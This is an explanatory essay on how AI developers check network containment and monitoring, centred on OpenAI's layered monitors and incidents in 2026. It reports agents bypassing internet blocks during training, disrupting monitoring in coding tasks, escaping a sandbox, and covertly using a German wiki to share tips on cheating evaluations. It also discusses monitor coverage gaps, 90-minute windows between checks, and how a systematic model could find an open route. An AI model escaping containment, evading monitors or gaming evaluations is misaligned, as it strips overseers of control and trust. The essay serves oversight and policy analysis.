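Under clause 2 of the imaginary office assistant's specification, the assistant may read ten sites live, and the network must refuse every other destination. Before relying on that clause, the developer needs to know whether its engineers set up the network as written, whether the block holds when a capable model tries to get past it, and whether anyone would notice a failure and stop it. Each question needs a different check, and a developer can pass one and fail another.

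| Question | Check | For the office assistant | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the engineers configure the rule as written? | Configuration review | Compare the network's actual list with Annex A, then try a site that isn't on it | A way out that nobody thought to try |
| Does the rule hold under pressure? | Red-teaming | Have people and models try to reach an eleventh site | Weaknesses that only a more capable attacker would find |
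| Would anyone notice a failure and stop it? | Logs, monitors and drills | Stage a breach, then time the alert and the shutdown | Activity that the logs and monitors don't cover |

### Reviewing the configuration

A test can give a model the wrong network access even when its instructions are correct. Irregular ran simulated contests that left models connected to the internet. It later traced its customers' disclosures to the same issue in one test scenario, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*.

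Finding the affected runs afterwards takes a lot of work. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cyber evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them. If each case was a single run, an auditor reading 300 random runs would have had less than a 1% chance of seeing any of them.

SC Media's commentary recommends that every evaluation leave a record of which version ran, which configuration applied, who approved it and what changed. Software companies keep similar records when they change a live product. With these records, a customer could ask months later whether its tests had used a set-up that turned out to be faulty.

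Developers can also test the network directly. Before each run, ordinary software on the model's machine could try to open a forbidden site, and the run would start only if the attempt failed. This check would probably have revealed the open connection in Irregular's tests. It would miss a gap that only an unusual request can find, and a persistent model may try many such requests.

### How OpenAI monitors its models

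In August 2026, OpenAI introduced monitoring that covers reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models from GPT-5.6 Sol upwards, and any tool use by Astra. Small classifiers first inspect a model's internal activity every time it generates a token. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events.

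Stephen Casper of Harvard, quoted in Scientific American, was surprised that OpenAI had not already been monitoring whole sequences and thinks the practice should be standard.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system finds concerning activity. If a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to prove that the alert is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. Requiring this proof is right because a needless pause usually does less harm than a real breach. However, staff who receive many false alarms may start to dismiss alerts too quickly.

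OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the cost of running a model, so a laboratory that spent $10 million on running monitored models would spend about $2 million more on monitoring them. OpenAI notes that the cost varies substantially between workloads. In The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a company spokesperson links the figure to internal research, so it is a poor guide to the cost of monitoring a consumer product.

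By late October the system had four layers. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that passes the first layer for further review. If the first layer misses a single bad action, the sample has a 5% chance of including it. If it misses 60 such actions, the chance that at least one is reviewed is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. Random sampling is therefore much better at finding a repeated failure than a single serious one.

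OpenAI skips the first layer for its riskiest work. In frontier reinforcement learning and internal use of Codex, a reviewer model reads the agent's recent activity at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room for more. Because a turn can last a long time, OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Even if everyone met their targets, an agent that broke out just after one check could have 30 minutes until the next and another hour while the system issued an alert and staff decided what to do, for a total of 90 minutes.

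Monitoring a model's reasoning also depends on that reasoning being informative. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much Astra's written reasoning could reveal about potential misbehaviour. Training that penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning can make this worse, because the model may learn to hide its plans. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines therefore recommend that automated graders not see the reasoning.

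### The breach of 20 September 2026

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline during training reached a public chatbot. According to the company's account in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, its safety case had assumed that the model could not access the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption proved false, but monitoring did detect the agent's access. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* gives the times of the alert and the first human review.

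| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| Network block | It stopped the agent's first direct request to the chatbot, but the agent found a gap |
| Monitor | It flagged the breach within 15 minutes |
| Human review | A responder began three minutes later |
| Automatic stop | It failed |
| Manual stop | Staff stopped the run about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert |
| Training reward | It already penalised the behaviour, according to OpenAI |

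Detection comfortably met OpenAI's 30-minute target, but the process for stopping the run did not work well. Under the August rules, staff should pause an activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If those rules applied to this alert, staff should have stopped the run about two hours earlier.

Part of the delay came from the automatic stop. Business Standard reports that its failure led to confusion about whether the run should have stopped. People can be slower to act when they assume an automatic safeguard has dealt with the problem or detected nothing serious. Regular drills would help, especially if the organisers sometimes disable the automatic stop without telling the responders.

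After confirming that the connection worked, the agent sent the chatbot 18 more questions, including four about ways to reach more of the web. OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones, which seems fair because it did little harm. But it was also the first incident since the company strengthened its security after July, so it was a better test of the new safeguards than any earlier incident.

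OpenAI then added blocking controls at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the breach. Suppose each layer misses one attempt in 100. If their failures are unrelated, both will miss the same attempt only once in 10,000, but if one mistaken setting can disable both, that could rise to nearly one in 100. OpenAI had already listed this lesson in its technical report on the July incident, which said that controls for prevention, detection and mitigation must be independent of one another.

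EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026) reports that agents disrupted OpenAI's monitoring during two internal coding tasks in October, and neither run stopped automatically. In one, the agent seems to have applied an instruction from its task too broadly, so it may not have been trying to escape oversight. OpenAI revised a review check in response. A cybersecurity researcher warned that monitoring is unreliable if the monitored agent can disable it. With the September training run, OpenAI now has three recent cases in which an automatic stop did not happen, though the training run and the coding runs may have used different stopping mechanisms.

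The company has also replayed the July activity with its expanded monitoring. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they originally broke into Hugging Face. Even if the company had responded as slowly as it did in September, it would have responded more than a day before the break-in.

That result is encouraging, but OpenAI had studied the July incident closely before it built the system, and a replay can't measure how staff would respond to the alert. OpenAI has acknowledged that as early as late May, an internal team observed an agent using a message board and also saw some forbidden internet access. The break-in still happened in July, even though people had some of the information they needed.

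### Red-teaming as evidence in a safety case

OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the network block would hold. Since October the company has included red-teaming in its safety cases, so it now has to look for evidence that the block fails. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that safety cases come from safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" for its own work. According to The Indian Express, it concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour can emerge each time the models become more capable.

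OpenAI's September guidelines recommend using checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, to attack the containment. The red team then becomes more capable as the model does. The guidelines also recommend testing every service the model could reach, including the stored copy of the web. A developer that tested only the main gateway could miss a gap in a supporting service that people don't think of as an internet connection.

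TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that in the exercise OpenAI described in October, agents running the company's strongest models, including the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra Cyber, used hundreds of billions of tokens trying to get out. They found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still had limited internet access, according to Business Standard. OpenAI patched the software, tightened the network restrictions and told the vendors what it had found. It also contributed fixes to several open-source projects, including the Linux kernel.

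OpenAI fixed vulnerabilities that a model in training might otherwise have found, which makes the environment safer. But when testers find weaknesses in almost everything they examine, more probably remain. The most useful evidence would be a second exercise of similar size that found far fewer vulnerabilities.

OpenAI claims that its monitors currently catch all attempts to get past its security, but accepts that more powerful models may discover unknown weaknesses. The claim can only cover attempts that OpenAI knows about. This is reasonable in a red-team exercise, because testers can compare the agents' full records with the alerts, but in ordinary training nobody has a separate list of attempts to check the alerts against.

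Developers need to test their monitors as well as their networks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming. An audit of current traffic can find failures that nobody anticipated, provided the auditors also read activity that raised no alert. It also needs trustworthy records. OpenAI's September guidelines suggest write-once storage, which prevents anyone, including an agent, from altering a transcript.

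### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a developer tests a restriction 300 times and sees no failures. If the tests are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^300, which is about 4.9% when p is 1%. The usual 95% standard rules out failure rates for which that chance is below 5%, so the highest rate it doesn't rule out is just under 1%.

After n clean tests, the highest plausible rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3 ÷ n when n is large. The last column applies that rate to a million sessions.

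| Clean, independent tests | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures this would allow in a million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | About 0.0001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower or even zero. But a developer will need an enormous number of tests to show that the rate is very low through testing alone.

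The tests also have to be independent. A developer that runs ten tasks 30 times each has 300 results but may have learned little more than it would from running each task once. The monitor also has to catch each failure. If it catches only 80% of failures, 300 tests without an alert are compatible with a true failure rate of about 1.25%.

A more serious problem is that a model looking for a gap can search more systematically than random tests do. Suppose a network has 1,000 possible ways out and the engineers have accidentally left one open. Each test tries one at random, so it has a 0.1% chance of finding the gap. After 300 tests, there is still about a 74% chance that none has found it. A model that tries each way out without repeating any will find the gap within 1,000 attempts, or about 500 on average, and it might make all those attempts in a single session.

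Once a model has found the gap, the old failure rate no longer means much. Another copy with access to the same notes can use the gap without having to search for it. In training, any reward that follows will make the model more likely to use it again. An accurately measured rate of 0.1% could rise to nearly 100% within days, even if nobody changes the network.

A good containment test should also include broken tools and impossible tasks, which are fairly common in real training. A model that can finish its work with the approved tools is less likely to probe the network, so 3,000 easy tasks may reveal less than 30 that it struggles to finish. The September agent, for example, began looking for other sources after its search tool returned unrelated results.

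A developer can't easily express the result of a red-team exercise as a percentage, since nobody knows how many attacks are possible or how many the testers covered. But if a strong model has searched hard for a gap and found none, that is better evidence that the restriction would hold against a model of similar strength than any number of tests in which nobody was searching. The evidence gets weaker when a more capable model arrives or the engineers change the network.

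### Outside evaluators inside the company

All the evidence so far comes from the companies or from outsiders they gave access to. METR and Redwood Research have each examined OpenAI's safeguards from the inside, in separate projects.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a test of OpenAI's internal monitoring that ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026. It reports that the testers had deep access to the company's code, the monitors' instructions and configuration, and internal documents, and that they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They wanted to know how much of the agents' work OpenAI monitored, and whether an agent could in principle disable or subvert the monitoring.

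CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports that METR found several new vulnerabilities and estimated that OpenAI's system was set up to monitor only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model. If a monitor catches 90% of the misbehaviour in the traffic it checks, and misbehaviour is equally common in all traffic, it catches about 68% to 85% of the total. It would catch less if misbehaviour were concentrated in the unmonitored traffic, which could happen if agents learned which traffic that was.

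The estimate describes the system as it was on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified this. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes other limits. OpenAI had the evaluators accompanied on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. The company received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, although they could in some earlier evaluations.

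Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full account of unpatched weaknesses would help attackers and could end up in the training data of future models. It would be harder to justify withholding the number of serious findings or whether outsiders had confirmed the repairs, since neither would help anyone attack the system.

In the other project, OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood to investigate the July break-in, and set the terms itself. Nolan reports that the investigation covered roughly the week of the breach and that the researchers had only a few days at OpenAI's offices. The investigation left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after that week.

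Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, argued that these terms made an independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal worried about the groups' incentives, since they rely on OpenAI's goodwill for future access. He wanted dozens of properly independent people to have as much time and access as they needed.

Both criticisms are fair, but the investigators still published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, including how readily agents joined the attack. Their dependence on the company is more likely to affect which questions they can ask than what they report. Anything outside the scope of such an investigation is therefore best treated as unexamined.

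Governments can do similar work while depending less on a company's goodwill. In earlier testing, Britain's AI Security Institute gave OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI fixed some of the problems through engineering and others through policy enforcement or further training. It also began testing its monitoring against a set of attacks the institute had discovered, which let it check whether the fixes had worked.

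In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to accepting embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. The July and August pilot is a useful guide to what they still need to settle. An embedded evaluator will find more problems than one who sees only what the company sends, but outsiders gain much less if the company chooses the scope, edits the summary and certifies its own fixes.

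The Straits Times reports that AI companies worry evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. A company can reduce that risk with controlled devices and confidentiality agreements, without having the final say over the evaluators' conclusions.

### The German wiki

Outsiders without any access found one of the clearest failures. OpenAI's agents spent about two months using DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, as a message board to share tips on cheating in evaluations. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts there and rebuilt the deleted pages from the public edit history.

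At first, the evidence linking the activity to OpenAI was circumstantial. About half the accounts had names that referred to the company, and the activity stopped abruptly after visits from web addresses linked to it. The visits are stronger evidence than the names, which anyone could have chosen. According to Nolan, Reuters also quoted unnamed OpenAI employees who had known about the wiki for weeks and had felt pressure from executives to keep quiet. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it, and denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

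Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI argued that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment that appears during training, evaluation and deployment. OpenAI promised to publish its own framework. The lack of a standard may explain why the company was unsure how to classify the incident, but it didn't need one to tell a website's owners that its agents had filled the site with messages.

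The wiki's moderators did notice something wrong and began deleting the pages in June, but the agents responded by moving to a backup page. People affected by a breach can help the developer catch it if they know whom to contact and someone at the laboratory reads the message. A developer could make reporting easier by having its agents identify themselves in every request, although an agent that has already escaped its restrictions might stop doing so.

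This kind of outside discovery depends on luck. A wiki keeps a public history of every edit, so the researchers could reconstruct what the agents had written even after the pages were gone. If the agents had used private file storage or email, outsiders might have found nothing. The lack of other discoveries like this one is therefore weak evidence that similar failures haven't happened.

### What the law requires

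The European Union's AI Act has the stricter reporting rules. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Nolan gives the deadlines as 15 days, or two days for the most severe incidents. The European Commission confirmed that it received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

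Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following its code of practice, which requires a written framework describing how they assess and reduce systemic risks. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a similar framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

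OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both sets of requirements. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The framework applies to models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", to internal models that might get around the mechanisms for overseeing them. That could include a model that escapes its sandbox, but an agent that asks a public chatbot for help with a search task falls far below that scale of harm.

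California's definition of a critical safety incident also includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan in September that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover events like the wiki incident.

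It can also be unclear whether a law covers models that a company uses only internally. In 2025, Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. They found that in most cases "deploy" could mean more than a public or commercial release, and some definitions explicitly included internal use. A regulator could therefore often argue that a law covers an internal agent, but the company could argue the opposite until a court or a clearer legal text settled the question.

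These reporting duties depend on how much harm an incident causes or threatens, not on which connections a model has. OpenAI's framework lists network controls among the measures that protect its models' weights and other critical assets from theft. But a developer can protect weights well and still let a model send messages to a stranger's website.

A law could instead require a report whenever a model violates a restriction that its developer has written down. The September breach would have qualified even though it hurt nobody, and regulators would learn about weak safeguards before they led to harm. But a developer could avoid reports by writing down fewer or vaguer restrictions. To prevent this, the law would have to set its own minimum, such as requiring developers to report whenever a model they describe as offline contacts a system outside the company.
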